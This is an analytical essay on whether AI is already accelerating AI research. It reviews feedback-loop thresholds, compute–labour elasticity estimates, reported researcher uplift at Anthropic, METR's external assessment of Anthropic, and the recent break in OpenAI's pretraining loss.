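Forethought's model begins after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether AI already helps research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They trace how a small improvement in AI affects research, and how that research in turn improves AI.

Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both recently grown about threefold a year, which suggests that a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises efficiency by 1%. A model trained with 1% more effective compute scores about 0.065 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index. For progress to sustain itself, that 0.065-point gain has to increase research effort by at least another 1%, which works out to about 15% for each full point.

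Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think AI has raised the productivity of Anthropic's staff by less than the factor of four that the staff estimated. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's help to engineers was hard to detect. If the staff are now four times as productive, each point has raised their productivity by about 9%. If they are only twice as productive, each point has raised it by only 4%. On the same scale, Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak means that AI has made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive.

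The conclusion depends on uncertain numbers. Threefold growth in efficiency is one of several published estimates, and another is tenfold a year. If the tenfold estimate is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so a gain of 9% is enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than efficiency, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher.

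An average can also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the last four of the 16 points, each of those points added 19%, above the threshold. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calculation "very loose".

Even a loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it, because AI may speed up only some parts of training. For example, if the code that controls the chips uses them at 50% of their maximum speed, perfect code would double the speed and leave nothing more to gain. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They also describe a narrow acceleration, close to what Reed predicts, in which AI keeps getting better at optimising algorithms without improving much at other work. However, a narrow AI might discover a method that lets models learn from much less data, and the benefits would then spread to other work.

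### Feedback through chips and money

In the calculations so far, only software improves. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two other feedback loops. Progress in one technology helps research on others, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is.

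Suppose, as a simplified example, that one doubling of cumulative research in both fields doubles software efficiency 0.6 times and doubles the computing power that a fixed budget can buy 0.7 times. Neither figure reaches 1, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on both, so the workforce doubles 1.3 times and progress accelerates. Forethought's first report puts the historical r for computer hardware much higher than 0.7, at about 5 to 7, though it warns that these estimates may be too high.

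The economic loop works through investment. Its condition, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, is that each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output. AI companies already spend some of their revenue on chips, but Cunningham and colleagues note that most of their money still comes from investors. For now, the loop depends on investors' expectations as well as AI's earnings.

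In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks didn't prevent this as long as automation spread fast enough. The six-year figure comes from a simple model, and Ord's argument that each cycle of the feedback loop takes time applies here too. But the result shows why an r below 1 for software would not by itself rule out a singularity.

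Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress without the others: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology, and 80% for the production of more chips. The two chip loops are slower than the software loop, so if software progress can't keep accelerating without them, an explosion could still happen, but it would probably take years rather than months.

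## Whether limited computing power would hold automated research back

Until a company gets more chips, its automated researchers have to share the ones it has. Sceptics think this would stop a software intelligence explosion early, because researchers can test a new training method only by training a model with it.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments, or 100 chips per researcher. If a million automated researchers replace them, each gets a tenth of a chip. An experiment that took a day on one person's chips would take nearly three years on an automated researcher's share, so most of the million would spend their time waiting.

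The shortage of computing power would get worse as the easy discoveries ran out, because each new discovery would take more experiments. Once the AI had made its experiments as informative as possible, progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow down. People disagree about how much testing careful thought could replace before then.

### Where the ceiling lies

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function. The usual one in this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution:

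Y = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, all measured as multiples of their present values, so they start at 1. The elasticity of substitution is σ, and ρ expresses it in the form the formula needs. The weight a measures how much compute matters today compared with labour. If a is 0.5, 1% more compute would help as much as 1% more labour. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = K^a · L^(1−a), the kind Redwood Research uses.

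Take equal weights, fixed chips and 1,000 times the labour. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or just under 2. Compute supplies almost all of the denominator, so even a million times the labour would hardly change the result. At higher elasticities the same workforce achieves much more:

| Elasticity (σ) | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
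|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

Any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling on the pace of software progress, but the ceiling may be too high to matter for a long time. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) discusses an argument by Epoch AI researchers that uses an elasticity of 0.7, taken from American manufacturing. That would limit software progress to between five and six times its present pace. Economists' estimates for other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which imply ceilings from about 2 to 100 times the present pace.

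The weights matter nearly as much as the elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, an input's share of spending equals its weight, which would give compute a weight of two thirds. At an elasticity of 0.83, 1,000 times the labour then makes progress only 4 times as fast instead of 10, and the limit on the speed-up from adding labour falls from 32 times to 7.6. Patel's forecast of six years' progress in one needs software to improve about 8.5 times as fast, so on these numbers no amount of labour would be enough. If the elasticity is 1, 1,000 times the labour makes progress 10 times as fast, which is enough for his forecast.

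The chips used to run automated researchers can matter too. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, a company that moved half its chips from experiments to automated researchers would gain nothing, however many researchers it ran.

### What four companies' spending suggests

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies instead. They first worked out what an explosion would require. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate θ·A^φ·F^λ, where A is the quality of the algorithms, F is research effort, given by a production function like the one above, and θ sets the scale. The exponent φ shows how past progress affects further progress, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work.

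If σ is below 1 and the chips are fixed, F can't rise past its ceiling, so growth explodes only if φ is above 1. But if φ is above 1, a fixed staff of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If σ is above 1, growth explodes if φ + λ > 1, which is the same as r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so growth explodes if φ + (1 − a)λ > 1.

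One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is based on how companies responded to prices. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so companies should have shifted heavily towards it if it can replace researchers. The data consist of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When pay doubled relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose about sixfold, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. With equal weights on labour and compute, 1,000 times the labour would then make progress about 330 times as fast, even with no additional compute.

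Whitfill and Wu then repeated their estimate, replacing compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs. They did this because the largest models have grown enormously, and an experiment may have to grow with them to be informative. The new elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the margin of error easily includes zero. At zero, researchers and experiments go together like left and right shoes, so a thousand times the labour would add nothing without more experiments.

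Both answers rest on the fact that the companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. A unit of compute was getting cheaper, and a buyer who spends a larger share on something as its price falls is probably using it to replace something else. But near-frontier experiments were getting more expensive, because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. If the companies spent a larger share on these experiments as the price rose, they probably couldn't do without them.

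A statistical argument supports the pessimistic version. Taking the size of training runs into account changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. But the pessimistic version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments depends on that ratio, so in their data it is the same for every company at all times. They warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the real ratio has changed.

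The ratio was almost certainly wrong for 2024. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. At all three companies, the rest of research therefore cost between three and nine times as much as the final runs, rather than a third as much. The elasticity depends only on changes, so this error would affect it if the size of the error varied over the decade. Outsiders don't have the earlier figures needed to check whether it did.

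The other data are not much better. The headcounts include people who don't do research, some of the pay figures come from job advertisements and sites such as Glassdoor, and Whitfill and Wu often had to guess which chips a company was using. The optimistic estimate falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of pricing compute. Whitfill and Wu call the 0.89 result qualitatively similar, but it is below the threshold of 1, though the difference is small enough that it could be chance. The pessimistic estimate stayed between −0.77 and 0.13 in every variation, but all the variations use the same assumed ratio. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

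### Learning more from the same chips

Davidson thinks the elasticity for AI research is higher than economists' estimates for other industries, most likely between 0.83 and 1. Those estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, but an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because factories need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs, and automated researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

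These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't provide a better one. Three practical ways to get more progress from the same chips matter more: running smaller experiments, choosing experiments better and using the chips more efficiently.

A company that runs experiments at a thousandth of the usual size can run a thousand times as many. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, provide some of the best evidence on what small experiments would miss. They started from an estimate that better algorithms made pretraining language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to account for the gain with small models. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. They also compared it with an LSTM, the older type of network that the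 transformer replaced. All these improvements together increased training efficiency less than tenfold. They estimated that everything they hadn't tested added less than another factor of ten.

Most of the remaining gain seems to appear only in larger models. The LSTM needed 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The transformer's advantage is about 77-fold when projected to the training runs of 2017. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could explain (on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

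That rule shows how small experiments can mislead. Researchers published a mistaken version in 2020, partly because they had tested small models, and others corrected it only in 2022. The transformer is a more encouraging case. A single small test would have made it look like merely a useful improvement, but Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage grew across a series of model sizes, all under 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. However, they knew in advance which design to test. Small models may also fail to reveal some discoveries. For example, experiments on a model as weak as GPT-2 would probably not have shown that training models to reason was worthwhile.

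A company could also cut its largest training run to a tenth of the usual compute, which would let the same chips run ten times as many experiments at close to full size. It would lose a factor of ten in effective compute, or about two years of progress if better software triples effective compute each year. If its research then ran ten times as fast, it would make up the loss in two and a half months. It could not do this many times, because its models would become too small to be informative.

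For any given list of ideas, choosing experiments better can at most eliminate the ones that fail. Karpathy's agent kept about one change in 35, so perfect foresight would have cut the number of experiments about 35-fold. A researcher whose ideas work one time in ten could save at most tenfold. Better ideas would add to this, but estimates of how much are largely guesswork. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. AI 2027's published forecast used a factor of 2.5.

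Companies could use their chips more efficiently. Denain and Wu assume that ordinary training uses 15–35% of a chip's maximum speed and reinforcement learning 5–20%. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs because of waiting, debugging and failed jobs. Running chips at maximum speed would give three to seven times as much computation in ordinary training and five to twenty times as much in reinforcement learning. No company will achieve that, and any gain from better efficiency can happen only once.

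Better algorithms could have a more lasting effect. If a company learns to train and run the same model with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability and twice as many automated researchers. Doubling both inputs doubles output at any elasticity, so the ceiling rises as software improves. Whether progress accelerates then depends on r again. This is Davidson's strongest argument, but it works only if experiments on models of that ability stay useful. If the company uses the better algorithms to train its next model at full size, an experiment at a hundredth of that size takes as much compute as before.

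Davidson answers that progress did not slow down over the past ten years, even though near-frontier experiments became scarcer because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. But a global shortage need not affect the leading companies. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024 and $4.5 billion on the rest of its research compute. That $4.5 billion would pay for 900 experiments, each costing 1% as much as all the final runs combined. The past decade therefore can't show what happens when a leading company runs short of such experiments.

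A forecaster who multiplies all these savings together and also assumes a high elasticity would count much of the saving twice, because the elasticity already measures how far labour can make up for a lack of chips.

Davidson tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that, despite these limits, effective training compute will grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. That is about ten years of software progress at the usual rate, so a ceiling on the speed-up below tenfold would rule it out. He finds such a low ceiling implausible, mainly because he and the AI researchers he spoke to could think of ways to save compute. With equal weights, his range of elasticities gives a ceiling of 32 or higher. With a weight of two thirds on compute, the low end of that range gives a ceiling of 7.6, which would rule out his forecast.

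### Companies with too little labour

It is hard to imagine what a million researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips. A thought experiment about slow corporations reverses the question and asks how much a company would lose if it had far less labour than today's. It compares three imaginary companies, each of which gets ten million chip-years of computing in total:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
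|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Today's median at a leading company | Typical of a company that has expanded quickly | As good as the world's best 100 |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp has one year and AI researchers that think 50 times as fast as people. Supporters of the argument guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. They argue that if having slower, fewer and weaker researchers sets a company back that much, having faster, more numerous and better ones should help it at least as much. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make 20 times as much progress as NormalCorp.

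Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why extra labour would stop helping at just the level human companies happen to be at. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than people could look at their own companies and wrongly conclude that faster thinkers would achieve little more, and people might be making the same mistake.

The production function makes this argument less convincing. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's time and a fifth of its staff, or 1/250 of its labour, while AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times NormalCorp's labour. With equal weights, and ignoring the differences in quality, the results are:

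| Elasticity | NormalCorp's progress compared with SlowCorp's | AutomatedCorp's progress compared with NormalCorp's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 125 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 33 times | 12 times |
| 1 | 16 times | 50 times |

The harder it is to replace compute with labour, the worse SlowCorp does and the less AutomatedCorp gains. So being sure that SlowCorp would do very badly is no reason to expect large gains at AutomatedCorp. The thought experiment is a good argument against the view that compute alone already determines the pace of research, but sceptics about AutomatedCorp need not hold that view.

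They still have to explain the coincidence, which commenters on the thought experiment debated at length. One explanation is that companies choose their own mix of staff and chips and stop adding to one when the other becomes the better buy, so both matter at the mix they choose. Human researchers do ask for more chips, but the slow aliens would have little reason to, because they couldn't write enough code to use the chips they had.

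Supporters of the argument reply that a company can't hire people who think 50 times as fast, so its present mix of researchers and compute is weak evidence of their value. They also note that the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, far more than the number of researchers. If research needed researchers and compute in fixed proportions, the extra compute should have stopped helping long ago.

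But if experiments have to grow with the models, the number of useful experiments hardly changed in that time, and the history is consistent with a low elasticity. The assumption that experiments must grow also reversed Whitfill and Wu's result. Its extreme form is hard to believe, because it implies that discoveries made on the small models of the past are useless now, yet companies still build on the transformer. A milder form, in which old discoveries remain useful but new ones require ever larger experiments, fits the history well.

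Other commenters objected that SlowCorp would fail for irrelevant reasons. It has 625,000 chips per researcher and only a week to use them, which isn't long enough for an ordinary pretraining run. The thought experiment addresses the time limit by making the chips 50 times as fast. Even so, SlowCorp would use methods that suit companies with many researchers and fewer chips. An industry that had always been short of researchers would have automated its experiments much earlier and might be nearly as productive as today's.

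AutomatedCorp would have the opposite problem, since it would inherit methods that suit a shortage of researchers. It might gain little at first and much more after redesigning its research around plentiful labour, as Davidson expects. If so, the elasticity could be much lower in the first weeks after automation than a year later.

### Measuring the elasticity

The randomised experiments that Cunningham and colleagues propose would measure the elasticity directly, but only if the amounts of labour they compare differ enormously. With equal weights, doubling the labour on fixed chips raises output 1.33 times at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.41 times at an elasticity of 1. Research results are far too noisy to reveal a 6% difference, so asking managers about twice the staff can't settle the question either. With 100 times the labour, output rises 2-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, 6-fold at 0.83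 and 10-fold at 1. A company can run a test on that scale by paying for 100 times as much work by AI agents, since it can't hire 100 times as many people.

The most useful version of the test would give groups of agents the same allowance of experiment compute and vary the amount of labour from 1 to 10 to 100. The company would then repeat the test with a target model ten times as large. If the agents needed ten times as much compute to make the same improvement, experiments have to grow with the models, and Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version would be the one to use. If the old allowance was nearly enough, results from small experiments carry over to larger models, and chips are less of an obstacle than sceptics think.

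Only a few companies could run this test properly, because it requires checking the winning methods in a training run close to full size. They would also have to repeat it as AI improves, because today's agents choose experiments badly and might waste labour that research-level AI would use well.

Company records could help sooner. If companies published how much compute they used each year for experiments of different sizes and how many researchers they employed, Whitfill and Wu could replace their assumed ratio with real figures. Anthropic's recent acceleration is a poor substitute for such data because extra compute, as well as better AI, may have contributed to it.

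## Checking reported speed-ups against the measured pace of progress

AI companies have begun to publish figures for how much AI speeds up their own research. Outsiders can't watch the work, but they can check whether the figures fit the measured pace of progress. If a company's researchers have become several times as productive, its models should be improving measurably faster. Outsiders can estimate how much faster with a formula for how labour and compute combine, then use indexes of AI capability to help check whether progress sped up by that much.

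### The companies' figures

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Redwood Research quotes the model's system card (a company's account of a model's abilities and risks), in which Anthropic called the figure consistent with its own experience.

The speed-ups reported by Anthropic's staff were lower before then and have been higher since. According to the LessWrong user wunan, staff who heavily used Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. A year later, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) mentioned informal reports of about 12x from staff who use unreleased models. These figures come from different groups of people, so they don't prove that uplift grew sixfold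 in a year.

Anthropic calls its eightfold increase in code per day "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, still infers that researchers are more than twice as productive, provided that each line of code is as useful as before. If code and other work count equally and each can partly replace the other, eight times the code with the same amount of other work makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. If half the new code is padding, the figure falls to 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

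Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces another measure, the share of the company's research and development that AI leads, which has risen from under 1% to 26%. This share is hard to convert into a speed-up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, a project would take 74% as long, making research 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because AI may be leading work that nobody would have bothered to do before.

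### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

METR's developer trials are the best evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In the 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They therefore overestimated its effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce a reported speed-up of 4x to about 2.7x, though the error may well have changed as AI improved.

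In a February progress report, METR (2026) found that newer AI seemed to speed developers up, but by then the trial had become unreliable. The trial measures what AI contributes by forbidding it on some tasks, and developers who depend on AI don't want to work without it. Some stay away, and others hold back the tasks on which AI would help them most. The remaining people and tasks benefit less from AI, so METR considered its estimated speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 too low.

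Researchers are even harder to test than programmers, because a research project can take months and its value may remain unclear for longer. In July, METR (2026) said it was very difficult to run an experiment that accurately estimates how much AI helps researchers. In METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng instead used 5,305 records of METR's own staff working with a coding agent. This method doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but it can set only an upper limit on the gain, because people also give AI jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

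Better surveys would help, since existing ones have avoidable faults. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used to argue that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Here Anthropic wanted to show that its AI could not do something, so a weak survey can understate AI's usefulness as well as overstate it.

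### Greenblatt's check

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt checked the fourfold figure with Redwood Research's formula, which multiplies labour^0.55 by compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, a fourfold uplift makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast if software accounts for two thirds of that progress, as he assumes, or 1.6 times as fast if software accounts for half, as Forethought assumes.

The table applies the same calculation to other figures.

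| Labour uplift | Origin of the figure | Software progress | Overall progress, if software is two thirds | Overall progress, if software is half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's own guess, April 2026 | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 | Heavy users of Opus 4.5 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 | Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | 2.1 times | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 | Informal staff reports, November 2026 | 3.9 times | 2.9 times | 2.5 times |
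| 40 | Anthropic's estimate of what it would take to double overall progress | 7.6 times | 5.4 times | 4.3 times |

Greenblatt concluded that Anthropic's uplift was very unlikely to be 4x. He guessed 1.55x, or 1.75x for engineering alone, and thought well-informed employees would give a number closer to 1.5x than to 4x. The respondents may have answered a different question, such as how much longer the same week's work would take without AI. They could also have imagined a staff four times as large, which is worth much less than making everyone four times as fast.

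If the uplift had truly been 4, his median forecast for an automated coder would have moved from four years away to about 1.3, and his median for AI that matches human researchers from five years to about 2.5. This is mostly because an uplift that large would have meant that AI was already much closer to these milestones than he had thought. Faster progress would have accounted for only a small part of the change.

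Greenblatt also disputed how much uplift would double overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that this required an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it observed. By Greenblatt's numbers, 5.3 is enough, and 40 would make progress more than five times as fast. Anthropic treats a doubling as a warning threshold, so using its own estimate, it could have mistaken a dangerous level of uplift for a safe one.

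Greenblatt's scepticism now looks excessive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. The formula gives a speed-up in that range for an uplift of 1.55. By September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and METR's estimate was soon higher. The formula may still be sound, since the error in the forecast could come entirely from using too small an uplift.

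### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, is the most thorough outside check so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

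Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact anything that wasn't already public, and said it redacted heavily to avoid helping competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the redactions may not conceal decisive proof.

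The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate relies partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's previous estimate was about 1.7, and that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared, with no lasting change of pace.

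The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and METR offered two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look bigger than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so including them would hide some of the acceleration. METR therefore said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

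The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at these tasks but more slowly at choosing experiments or interpreting results, which current agents do badly. That would matter a lot for the feedback loop, because research-level AI also has to choose experiments and interpret results.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% estimate, so readers largely cannot check it.

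Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's, but the public could not have known this. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was higher, but thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

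Cotra applied Greenblatt's check in reverse, estimating the labour uplift from measured progress. She reasoned that if AI roughly doubles the pace of overall progress while training compute grows as before, software must be improving about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the labour uplift must be the square of that, or 4 to 9. She then raised it to perhaps 10, because faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner. This is surprisingly close to the staff's informal figure of 12.

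The agreement depends on generous choices. METR credited AI with only 80% of the acceleration, which makes AI's contribution to overall progress a factor of about 1.7 instead of 1.9. By Greenblatt's formula, that requires a labour uplift of about 3.8. If the acceleration is only a factor of 1.4, the uplift is about 2. The measured pace is therefore compatible with any uplift from what heavy users reported in 2025 to Cotra's 10, depending on how METR measures the pace and how much harder discoveries have become. The fourfold uplift that Greenblatt found implausible is near the middle of that range.

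### Tadepalli's objection

These calculations assume that labour changed while experiment compute followed its earlier trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is unlikely. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable, so the company has a strong reason to provide more. Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not research compute.

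Tadepalli also uses Greenblatt's formula. If AI makes labour K times as productive and the company responds by multiplying its research compute by K, software progress becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55% of the gain and compute 45%, a split given in Barlark's summary of the argument, *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026). Tadepalli applies these shares to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. METR had already attributed the remaining 20% to other causes.

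For overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast, software progress has to be about 2.35 times as fast. If research compute had stayed on its old path, that would take a labour uplift of about 4.7. But if Anthropic gave its researchers 2.35 times as much compute as they would otherwise have had, an uplift of 2.35 would be enough.

Comments from Anthropic's employees support Tadepalli. One told METR that people could "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones worked, and another said that the remaining bottlenecks were ideas and compute, not code. METR expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the following year. Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can assign more chips to experiments.

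The weakest part of Tadepalli's argument is the assumption that each additional chip costs the same as the last. Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers, which gets more expensive as research uses a larger share. If rising costs lead the company to add less compute, AI deserves more of the credit. But Tadepalli calculates that the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute before AI's share of the credit reached 80%. Anthropic could also have added too little compute because it was slow to reassign its chips. For AI's share to reach 80% that way, the company would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year, and Tadepalli doubts that a leading company would neglect such an important decision for so long.

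Giving labour a weight of 90% in the formula would also reconcile METR's figure with the measured pace of progress. That weight is hard to defend, because AI companies spend more on research compute than on research staff, and a sensible company spends most on whatever contributes most.

A more basic weakness is that Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. He may also subtract some of it twice, because METR could already have included research compute in the 20% it attributed to other causes. If so, AI's true share is higher than 44%. Without Anthropic's records, the 44% figure is more useful for showing what METR's public account leaves open than for replacing METR's estimate.

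Tadepalli's way of counting, which doesn't credit AI with the gains from extra compute, is the right one for assessing a software intelligence explosion, because such an explosion has to work on a fixed stock of chips. People could accept all of Tadepalli's numbers and still say that AI caused most of the acceleration, because Anthropic would not have added the compute if AI had not made it so useful. That way of counting is reasonable for predicting how fast Anthropic will improve next year, when it will have more chips.

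### OpenAI's pretraining record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the best way to follow AI progress is to track how well models predict text at the end of pretraining. The usual measure is *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among when it predicts the next token. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better for both. On November 22, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

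In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. METR's range for the ratio between the two rates is four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

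The sevenfold acceleration is partly due to a very low earlier rate, so it is weaker evidence of a feedback loop than it seems, even though the loss normally falls more slowly as models improve. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

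The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI's recent history explains most of the break. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its old problems, applied a backlog of ideas from human researchers, and used computing power it had already accumulated. Each of these steps would lower the loss quickly, but OpenAI could not repeat them.

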